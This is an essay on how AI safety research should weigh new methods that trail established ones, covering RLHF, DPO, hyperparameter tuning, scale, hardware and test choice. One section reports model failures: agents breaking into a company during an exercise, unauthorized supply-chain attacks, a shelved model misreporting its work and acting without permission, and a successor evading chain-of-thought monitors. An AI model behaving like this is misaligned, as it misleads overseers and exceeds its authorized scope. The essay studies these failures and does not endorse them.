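# How AI safety research should treat rival methods that start out behind established ones

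## Established safety methods, their rivals and what falling behind means

AI safety research looks for ways to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to limit the harm when they do not. Developers of large language models (systems that learn from text to write text and, increasingly, to operate software) mostly rely on one sequence of training and testing steps that they have refined over several years. Other researchers propose methods that would replace or outperform parts of that sequence. These new methods usually do worse at first, partly because nobody has yet spent years tuning them, and the field has to decide whether to drop them or keep funding them. That decision depends largely on what exactly the new method does worse at, and on whether the established method is good enough.

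### How the established pipeline works

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed a neural network an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it better predicts the next fragment of text. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, says the company trains its models on public material from the internet, information from partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers supply or generate.

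Pretraining turned out to matter for safety. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how, in 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether an AI could ever understand human values. The leading systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds (AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself). Pretraining on text written by people exposes a model to many examples of honesty and harm, which board games don't provide. But a pretrained model can continue a threatening letter as readily as a kind one, so developers still have more to do.

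Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write or select examples of good answers, and developers train the model further on them. The model then answers questions instead of just continuing text, and declines some requests.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with qualities that people recognise more easily than they can write them out. The model produces two answers, A and B, to the same prompt x, and a person marks the better one. From a large stock of such choices developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption ties scores to choices in this way:

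P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that people should pick A about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, less a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model they started with. In symbols, they look for the policy π (the model's rule for turning prompts into answers) that maximises

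average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer, π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how far the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising its score without restraint tends to produce answers that score well but that nobody wants.

Human raters are slow and expensive. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a variant, constitutional AI, in which an AI model compares answers according to a list of written principles, replacing many of the human judgments. The model must already have learned what words like "helpful" and "harmless" mean, which is one reason pretraining on human text made such a difference. Reinforcement learning has since spread to other parts of training. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*,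 a Polish news report, says that OpenAI uses it to train models to reason at length before they answer, and that this process helps them follow safety rules.

The last method is safety evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two of the company's models, covers, for example, jailbreaks (prompts that people write to get round a model's refusals), prompt injection (hostile instructions in a web page or file the model reads), false statements and conversations about mental health. It also includes tests of alignment, the fit between what a model does and what people want from it. These tests check whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and avoids deceiving users.

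Developers use the results differently depending on the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's procedure for misuse. Evaluators first check whether a model can do the dangerous thing. If it can, a red team (people who play the attacker) tries to break the defences. The team gets extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the defences work, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than the testers. Developers then add monitoring software and limit access to the finished model in case the training did not work.

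### Rival techniques and rival research programmes

A rival method is one whose proponents want it to replace some part of this pipeline or expect it to do better. Researchers measure a new method against a baseline, an existing or simpler method that does the same job. The choice of baseline matters a lot. Suppose a team invents a training procedure that makes a model refuse questions about explosives. RLHF and a single line in the model's instructions telling it to refuse are both fair baselines. If the procedure narrowly beats RLHF but loses to the single line, it has little to offer for that job.

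Some rivals swap one step and leave everything else standing. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, is a rival technique in this sense. It starts from the fact that the RLHF maximisation has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for the reward gives

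r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

where c depends on the prompt alone. The formula for human choices contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so c cancels. This leaves an expression for the chance that a person prefers A to B with no separate reward model in it, and developers can train the language model directly to make the recorded choices probable. They save themselves a second network and a delicate round of reinforcement learning.

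DPO and RLHF share the same underlying idea of safety. Both use the same pairs of answers, and both aim for a model whose answers people prefer. This makes a fair comparison easy to arrange, because researchers can train copies of one starting model with each method on the same data and have the same judges compare the outputs.

A rival research programme starts from a different idea of what makes a system safe. One example is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It requires a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system can affect, a formal specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions satisfy it. Human approval of the system's answers plays little part, and there is no obvious way to compare a proof with an RLHF model on the same jailbreak test. Programmes also change over time while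 their members keep certain shared commitments, an idea on which the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos built his account of research. A failed experiment may therefore discredit one version of a programme without discrediting its central idea.

The distinction between the two is not always clear. Google DeepMind's plan includes AI control, in which developers treat the model as an untrusted insider and try to prevent harm even if training has failed to align it. This approach rests on a different idea of safety from RLHF, but in practice it works as a second layer on top of the same pipeline.

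Shah and colleagues concentrate on safety methods that fit current training because they want safeguards that a developer could put in place quickly at any moment. They think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They grant that some other approaches could give stronger and more general guarantees, but doubt that those will be ready in time. Because this argument depends on timing, it favours methods that fit current training even over a rival that would be safer in the end, and it would be much weaker if powerful systems turned out to be decades away.

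### What it means to be behind

A rival method may be behind an established one because it scores lower on the same test, fits poorly with what researchers already know, or costs more to use. People often shift between these complaints, although the remedies have little in common.

A lower score is the most visible deficit and often the easiest to fix, since tuning may raise it. Researchers first need to check that the gap is real, because some reported deficits may be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of how researchers test language models, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. The survey also cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found the leading systems bunched closely together on 29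 of them.

Poor fit with the evidence is harder to see, because a method can have this problem without having lost any test. Much thinking about alignment in the 2010s assumed that an AI would learn by trial and error, in a way alien to human thought, and that its makers would have to get its values right on the first try. Experience with language models counts against both assumptions. Supporters of a method designed only to install human values in a system that has none must now account for how much language models seem to absorb from text. Tuning the method will not help with that, so they need new evidence or a changed claim, for instance that a model can understand human values perfectly well and still not act on them.

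A method can also be behind because it costs more money or makes the model less useful. Shah and colleagues write that unlearning, the attempt to remove a dangerous capability from a model altogether, may damage legitimate uses so much that nobody could use it in practice. The established pipeline can also make models less useful. GeekWeek reports that one version of GPT-6.2, a model OpenAI released in November 2026, refused reasonable requests slightly more often than before in tests with difficult prompts. Engineering can reduce such drawbacks, and a developer or regulator can also decide to accept them for the sake of safety, but neither can make a method work if its central assumption is false.

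### Accepting, pursuing and relying on a method

Accepting a method means believing that it works, pursuing it means spending research effort on it, and relying on it means depending on it in a deployed system. Arguments about rival methods go wrong when people use evidence that bears on one of these decisions to settle another.

Unlearning is an example of a method that can be worth funding before it is safe to rely on. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the dangerous knowledge stays inside it, so a clever jailbreak can sometimes get it out. Unlearning would remove the knowledge. Shah and colleagues call that the ideal, but say it has so far proved technically elusive. A funder could sensibly pay five people to work on unlearning, but a company would be reckless to release a model with expert knowledge of pathogens and trust unlearning alone to contain it. Suppose, with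 invented numbers, that the project has a one in ten chance of producing a method that works. That may be an excellent bet for the funder if success would close off a whole class of attacks, but the company would face a nine in ten chance that its only safeguard fails.

So whether a method is worth pursuing depends on what it might become, how much effort it would take to find out and how many people are already trying. Relying on a method requires much stronger evidence, especially if a failure would do a lot of damage, though less is needed when other safeguards are in place.

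Developers can also rely on a method without fully accepting it, as they routinely do with the established pipeline. Google DeepMind, for example, trains its models to behave well but also plans for the possibility that they will not. Developers still disagree so much about whether the pipeline is adequate that the only other responsible option seems to be waiting.

### Whether the leading methods are good enough

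A safety method is meant to secure a target property, such as good behaviour in systems more capable than today's. Some method always ranks first, even if none secures that property. OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show how far the top-ranked method can fall short.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and its *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the company's most aligned. The claim rested partly on a new test. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity exercise. The new test measured how often a model facing a hard or impossible task went beyond its authorized target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release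 over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in other, simulated tests that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others depend on. Both results can be right, since the tasks differed. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have concluded that the problem of models overstepping their limits was close to solved.

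OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, at times failing to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task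 gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

One shelved model is weak evidence against a whole way of training. OpenAI has not published which change in training caused the regression, so outsiders cannot tell whether the method was flawed or a sound method was badly applied. The episode does establish that a leading developer, with the best-tuned methods in the field, could produce a model that was ahead on capability but below the developer's own safety standard. *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, published by Asianet Newsable, reports that the company planned to keep the underlying model, which it would not yet rely on, and put it through more reinforcement learning.

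On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It had meanwhile paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The accompanying safety report, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1, although the tests may not be the same and nothing in the published comparison shows that OpenAI lowered its standards. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it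 writes out before answering. Zvi expects tests to become more misleading as models advance, and concludes that unchanged scores mean lost ground. That conclusion is his own inference, but the finding on evaluation awareness gives it some support.

Researchers disagree about whether these are solvable engineering problems. The most confident person in Transformer's survey of opinion is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that pretraining on human data gives a model that already understands human values fairly well, and that developers can survive many failures because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks such an advantage is ruled out because models are too expensive to build, they improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. Dalrymple, who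 proposed guaranteed safe AI, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He evidently thinks the leading methods have done better than he expected. Even a 5% chance of extinction is a very high risk for a technology, and it leaves plenty of room for other methods.

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who lead alignment teams at Anthropic, agree that developers can learn from one model to the next, but neither thinks this settles the matter. Leike says the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman, and Hubinger thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than the people checking them. Their doubts carry some weight because both work for a company that depends on the current pipeline. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation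 Redwood Research, expects much to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

The two camps disagree less about present-day systems than their headlines suggest. Their main disagreement is over whether failures will stay visible and survivable as models improve. The autumn's events partly support each side. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1's faults before release and had a successor out within two months, as Garriga-Alonso says should happen. But a model that misreports its own actions presumably has some understanding of honesty, so understanding human values was not enough. Catching and correcting faults also works only while tests reveal what a model will do outside them, and the evidence from GPT-6.2 on this point is worrying.

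Anyone who shares Garriga-Alonso's view has little reason to protect rival methods that are behind. Greenblatt's view supports a different conclusion. He says the baseline methods for using AI to supervise stronger AI have worked better than he expected, but people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

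## What a poor early result does and does not show

A method may score badly because it is worse than the established one, but the shortage of effort that Greenblatt describes can also explain a bad score. Scores depend partly on how long researchers have spent adjusting the method, how large a model they tried it on, what equipment they had and which test they chose.

Researchers can often tell these explanations apart by changing one condition at a time and watching the gap between the two methods.

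| Possible cause of the gap | What to change | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Less tuning | Give both methods the same number of attempts at finding good settings | The gap shrinks or reverses |
| Too small a scale | Repeat the comparison at several sizes of model or dataset | The gap narrows as size grows |
| Missing hardware or tools | Count arithmetic operations instead of hours, or use equipment that suits the rival | Most of the gap disappears |
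| A test built around the incumbent's aims | Use a test closer to the target property, chosen in advance | The ranking changes |
| Real inferiority | Each of the above in turn | The gap stays |

Several causes can operate at once, and an excuse is much easier to offer than to demonstrate.

### How extra tuning can make the worse method win

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose because training does not learn them. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a network's internal numbers. Another is the penalty β in RLHF. Nobody can calculate the best values in advance, so researchers try many combinations and report the best score, and each additional trial gives them another chance of a high one.

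Suppose an established method scores 70 on average across the settings its developers might try, and a rival scores 72. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. The established method's developers run 100 trials, while the rival's developers can run only 4. On average, the best of the 100 scores about 77.5 (2.51 standard deviations above 70) and the best of the 4 scores about 75.1 (1.03 standard deviations above 72), so the rival looks 2.4 points worse even though its average is 2 points higher.

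| Number of trials | Established method, expected best | Rival, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 73.1 | 75.1 |
| 19 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| 100 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

If a rival method is two points better but gets 4 trials against the established method's 100, it still loses about 84% of the time. If the two methods were equally good, it would lose 96% of the time. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower their probability that the rival is better only from 50% to about 47% after seeing it lose. If both methods had been given four trials, the same loss would lower that probability to about 33%.

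The effect depends on how much the settings affect the score. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 3, the rival would win by more than a point with its four trials. A normal distribution also has no upper limit, whereas real scores tend to cluster near the best a method can do. Once both methods have levelled off, more tuning will not help the weaker one catch up.

Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers publish the expected best score for every number of trials instead of one final figure. They can calculate it from trials they have already run. If F(v) is the share of those trials that scored v or less, then n random trials will all score v or less with probability F(v)ⁿ. It follows that

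expected best of n = Σ v · [F(v)ⁿ − F₋(v)ⁿ]

where F₋(v) is the share that scored strictly below v, and the sum runs over the observed scores. In the example, the established method's developers could use their own 100 results to work out that four trials would have given them about 73.1, two points less than the rival.

Card and colleagues compared two methods on a task in which a program sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and the network was ahead with more. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Two honest researchers, one with time for five trials and one with time for fifty, would have recommended different methods. It also matters whether the budget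 is measured in trials or in time. One trial of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, and one of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so an equal allowance of time would have given logistic regression many more trials.

Card and colleagues derive a rule from this for comparing methods with unequal budgets. If the method with fewer trials wins, running more trials of it will not overturn the result. If the method with more trials wins, as it did against the rival in the example, either the method or the extra trials could be responsible. Readers often lack the information to apply this rule. Only 10% of fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing gave the number of trials, and 8% gave the range of settings searched.

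Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula is biased, tends to underestimate performance and gives poor confidence intervals, and derived an unbiased alternative. Several of the original researchers then compared three such formulas in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, apparently because an unbiased estimate can still vary a lot from sample to sample. The dispute is about how precisely the curve can be drawn, and neither side denies that which model is better can depend on the budget.

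A comparison may be unfair even if both methods get the same number of tuning trials. People who know a popular method well start their search from settings that already work, and nobody can say how many trials that knowledge saves. RLHF's usual settings come from years of work at several companies, so if RLHF and a rival each get 100 trials this month, the rival will still be less tuned.

### How a weak baseline flatters a new method

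Unequal tuning also often favors the new method, because researchers have much more reason to tune a method they propose than one they hope to beat. Card and colleagues found signs of this in a 2018 comparison of four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It took about 2 random tuning trials to match the simplest baseline's published score and about 20 to match the newly proposed model's. With many trials, all four models did substantially better than their published scores.

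The most thorough evidence comes from research on optimizers, the rules for adjusting a network's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Most language model developers have long used one called AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements, typically claiming that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but few developers have switched.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned every optimizer one setting at a time, keeping whatever helped, until nothing improved further. They measured each competitor's speed by how much text AdamW would need to reach the same prediction error.

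Several earlier papers used AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, so tuning the baseline could have produced most of the claimed improvement. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. At that size, the faster training no longer improved results on other tasks. Across ten benchmarks, AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon, one of the strongest challengers, averaged 66.98.

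Giving every optimizer the same settings can make a comparison unfair, because different optimizers work best with different settings. The optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the network's weights towards zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Comparing optimizers partway through training can also mislead, because their error curves sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell towards the end.

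Even careful researchers can produce a weak baseline by accident. The developers of the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. When Wen and colleagues tested Sophia with shuffled text, it offered no significant speedup on models below half a billion parameters. Soap's developers had searched separately for good AdamW settings. They claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, which Wen and colleagues say came closest to their own measurements.

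So some of the new optimizers did work, but less well than claimed, and how much less is still in dispute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the shrinking advantage may itself result from poor tuning. They derived rules for adjusting each optimizer's settings as a network grows. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished with the wrong rules.

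A small mistake in a method's settings can make it look much less efficient than it is, because prediction error falls slowly as computation increases. If the error L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation, then a small percentage change in L corresponds to a percentage change in C that is 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. With α at 0.05, an error 2% too high makes a method look as if it needs roughly 40% more computation.

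Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from patterns in the smaller ones. The check they describe, a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, was for AdamW, so the newer optimizers may have been under-tuned at the size where their advantage shrank. That would make a study designed to expose weak baselines slightly unfair to the newer optimizers, although its main finding about the GPT-3 recipe would stand. Neither study goes beyond 1.4 billion parameters. Kimi K2, a far larger Chinese model, was trained with a variant of Muon, which shows that Muon can train very large models but not how quickly AdamW would have done the same job.

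What a poor early result shows depends partly on who ran the comparison. Proponents have usually tuned their own method as hard as they could, so if it loses in their own paper, poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason. If it wins there, the first thing to check is the baseline, which may have been tuned less carefully. When a company that depends on the established pipeline tries a rival for an afternoon with default settings, poor tuning could easily explain a loss, but a weak baseline is unlikely to explain a win.

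### When larger experiments change the ranking

Good training settings change as models grow, so in the optimizer dispute it is hard to separate the effects of tuning from those of scale. In image recognition, the ranking of two model designs reversed as researchers added training data.

A convolutional network scans a picture with small filters, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, makes far fewer assumptions about images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into square patches and fed the patches to a transformer as if they were words. When they trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures, its accuracy was a few percentage points lower than that of convolutional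 networks of similar size.

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" suggested that the convolutional network's assumptions helped most when data were scarce, and that a transformer could learn the same patterns from enough pictures. The paper tested this by training both designs on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million pictures, and on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million. One of the smaller transformers did much worse than a comparable convolutional network with 9 million pictures and better with 90 million or more. A larger pair followed the same pattern. After training on the full collection, the best transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same pictures, and used about a quarter of the computation. In a more controlled comparison, transformers needed between a quarter and half of the computation for the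 same performance.

Anyone who had seen only the result from 1.3 million pictures could reasonably have dropped the transformer. Blaming the small dataset was credible because Dosovitskiy and colleagues could explain why the transformer was behind, their explanation implied that more data would close the gap, and the experiment could have proved them wrong.

After transformers overtook convolutional networks, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) pointed out that the two differed in training as well as design, which made it hard to say where the transformer's advantage came from. The paper describes gradually updating a convolutional network with design choices borrowed from transformers until it competed well with them on accuracy and on how it behaved at larger sizes. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then trained convolutional networks on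 about four billion labelled pictures. The networks matched the reported performance of transformers with similar computing budgets, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

The transformer did overtake convolutional networks at large scale in 2020, but that result compared two particular versions of the methods. Part of the convolutional networks' deficit seems to have come from dated design and training, the kind of handicap people usually cite to excuse a newcomer's poor results. Convolutional networks remained viable after that loss, as the transformer had after losing at small scale.

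Someone who blames model size for a safety method's poor early result should be able to show the gap with the established method narrowing across three or more sizes. Two sizes are too few because chance can easily make the gap appear to narrow. If the gap stays constant or grows, size is a poor explanation. This is harder to test in safety research because the size that matters may be that of a model nobody has built yet. One method can also overtake another as researchers gain experience with them over months or years, but no single experiment can test for that.

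### Hardware, software and the return of neural networks

An idea can also lose because the technology of its time suits a competitor. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Her main example is neural networks.

Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network, in 1958. But from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which reason with facts and rules that people write down. Meanwhile, others were developing the parts of modern neural networks. Hooker dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963. This procedure works out how much each internal number contributed to an error, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks appeared in 1982, and researchers combined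 them with backpropagation in 1989. Yet she writes that about three decades passed before the field widely accepted deep networks as promising.

She first points out that neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, a job made up of many small calculations that a machine could do at the same time. The ordinary processors of the time worked through instructions in sequence and repeatedly had to wait for data from memory, so training a network with many layers was impractical. Several groups built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these machines suited symbolic programs, and the few chips designed for neural networks failed because their market was too small. AI researchers also mostly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were good at logic but clumsy for neural networks.

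Progress resumed when researchers began in the 2000s to train neural networks on graphics processors, which engineers had developed for video games and animation. Between 2011 and 2015, ever deeper networks made large gains on ImageNet. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

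That is good evidence that hardware held neural networks back, but Hooker says only that it explains the delay "in large part". Some of the papers she cites on running neural networks on graphics processors date from 2004 and 2006, several years before the breakthrough results. ImageNet did not exist until 2009, and without a large labelled dataset a deep network would have had little to learn from. Better training techniques arrived in the same years. Old hardware also did not rule out every useful application, since banks were using small convolutional networks to read cheques in the 1990s. Nobody can rerun the 1980s with modern chips and old data, or with old chips and modern data, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

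The example also suffers from hindsight, because people tell the story of neural networks only now that neural networks have succeeded. There is no matching list of ideas whose supporters blamed the hardware, got better hardware and failed anyway, so a funder cannot learn from this episode how often the excuse turns out to be true.

With a current method, researchers can check where it falls behind. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but Hooker reports that their performance collapses on chips specialised for multiplying grids of numbers. Their slowness on those chips is partly due to the chips. If capsule networks also made more mistakes than established methods when given as much time as they needed, the hardware would not explain the difference. This check would not have been conclusive for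 deep networks in the 1980s, because nobody could run one large enough to work well.

Hardware can also influence a ranking without anyone noticing. Semenov and colleagues published an optimizer comparison at about the same time as Wen and colleagues, but ranked different methods highest. Wen and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text each optimizer processed per step. They had used 128 specialised chips, which work efficiently only with large batches. Semenov and colleagues appeared to have used between one and eight graphics processors, which are better suited to small batches, and small batches favour different optimizers than large ones do.

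### How the choice of test picks the winner

The last excuse, that the test was wrong, is the most specific to safety. Everyone agrees that an image classifier should name the right object, but people want several things from a safe language model, and these can conflict.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training a model on preferences. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers commonly use for RLHF, and DPO does without a separate reward model. KTO learns from answers marked as good or bad instead of from pairs of answers. ORPO combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning in a single step. All four started from the same fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, and a much larger model judged the answers on five qualities.

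None of the four methods came first on every test. DPO and KTO were the most accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question, while DPO and PPO were the safest. PPO best balanced conciseness with what Janiak and colleagues call proactivity, which means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. DPO tended to write at length, which improved its proactivity but made it less concise. All four methods gave broadly similar levels of diversity in their answers.

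Even within safety, the models' ranking depended on which prompts were used. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, first on prompts like those in its training and then on two unfamiliar collections, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The models were set to give their more predictable answers.

| Training method | Familiar prompts | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
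| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

KTO looks slightly safer than PPO on familiar prompts, but on the unfamiliar prompts in DataAdvisor it complied with more than a third of the harmful requests, while PPO complied with almost none. Developers care mainly about requests that nobody anticipated, so the unfamiliar prompts are the better proxy for safety, and a team that tested only on familiar ones would have picked the wrong method.

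The exact ranking is less reliable than the lesson about tests. Janiak and colleagues used one small, old model. They tuned only PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model and took its other settings from earlier work, so the tuning problem applies here too. The automated judge is a smaller worry, at least on safety, where it agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time.

A test can also favour an established method by measuring what that method is designed to improve. Many comparisons of language models report a win rate, the share of answers that a judge prefers, and RLHF trains models to produce answers that judges prefer. Janiak and colleagues suspect that earlier win rates partly reflected style or brevity, not only accuracy. AI control, which tries to limit the damage a badly aligned model can do, would not raise a model's win rate even if it worked perfectly.

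A rival method's proponents would be right to ask for a different test, but they should have to name it before they see the results. If the rival is exactly as good as the incumbent and has an even chance of coming out ahead on each of five independent tests, the chance that it wins at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Proponents who may choose the test afterwards will therefore nearly always be able to report a win.

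### When the rival really is worse

If the other explanations for a poor result have been fairly tested and ruled out, the rival method is probably worse. Nobody can prove this completely, since there is always another setting to try, but the case is strong when both methods have stopped improving with further tuning, the gap holds at several model sizes, and the rival loses on a test its own supporters chose. The case is stronger still if the winner is a simple method that has received little effort, because unequal budgets are then unlikely to explain the gap. This happened when simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding recognisable concepts inside a network.

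The checks vary widely in cost, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones. Researchers can work out the expected best score for a given number of trials from records they should already have. Running finished models through another test is usually cheap as well. A fair search over settings for both methods costs more, and repeating it at several sizes can cost more than the original project. A small team may be unable to pay for that, in which case its method's poor result remains ambiguous, and a funder has to decide whether resolving the question is worth the money.

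These checks apply to a single version of a method. Its supporters can propose a changed design, as the defenders of convolutional networks did, but they then need to say what the new version should achieve that the old one could not.

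## How philosophers of science judge a new research programme

When a method loses a fair test and its supporters bring out a changed version, they may have learned from the failure or be making excuses. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over how to tell which. They argued mostly about past disputes in physics and astronomy whose outcome is now known, so readers can check each proposed rule against history.

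### Popper's rule and why astronomers broke it

Karl Popper gave the strictest answer in the 1930s. He held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He thought scientists should propose bold theories, say in advance what would make them give those theories up, try hard to refute them, and discard any that fail. He objected to rescuing a refuted theory by adding an assumption just for that purpose. On a strict reading of his rule, researchers would have to abandon a safety method that failed a fair test.

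The rule looks like simple logic. If a theory T implies an observation O, and O doesn't happen, then T is false. But the French physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out in 1906 that real tests are more complicated. Newton's laws alone don't tell an astronomer where to find Mars tonight. She also needs the masses and positions of the planets, and some beliefs about how her telescope works. What she tests is

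(T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O

where the As are these extra assumptions. If O doesn't happen, she knows only that at least one item in the brackets is false.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, took this further in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). He imagined that the radio telescope at Jodrell Bank finds planets moving in a way that contradicts the best theory of gravity. Astronomers could blame either that theory or the theory of radio optics they used to turn the telescope's signals into positions, because the experiment establishes only that the two theories conflict.

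Similarly, in 2011 physicists timed a beam of neutrinos over 730 kilometres, and it seemed to travel faster than light. Danielson and Graney (2014) recall in *The Case Against Copernicus* that almost everyone correctly blamed the measurements instead of Einstein's theory. In AI safety, a newly trained model may score badly for honesty because the automated judge marked its answers wrongly.

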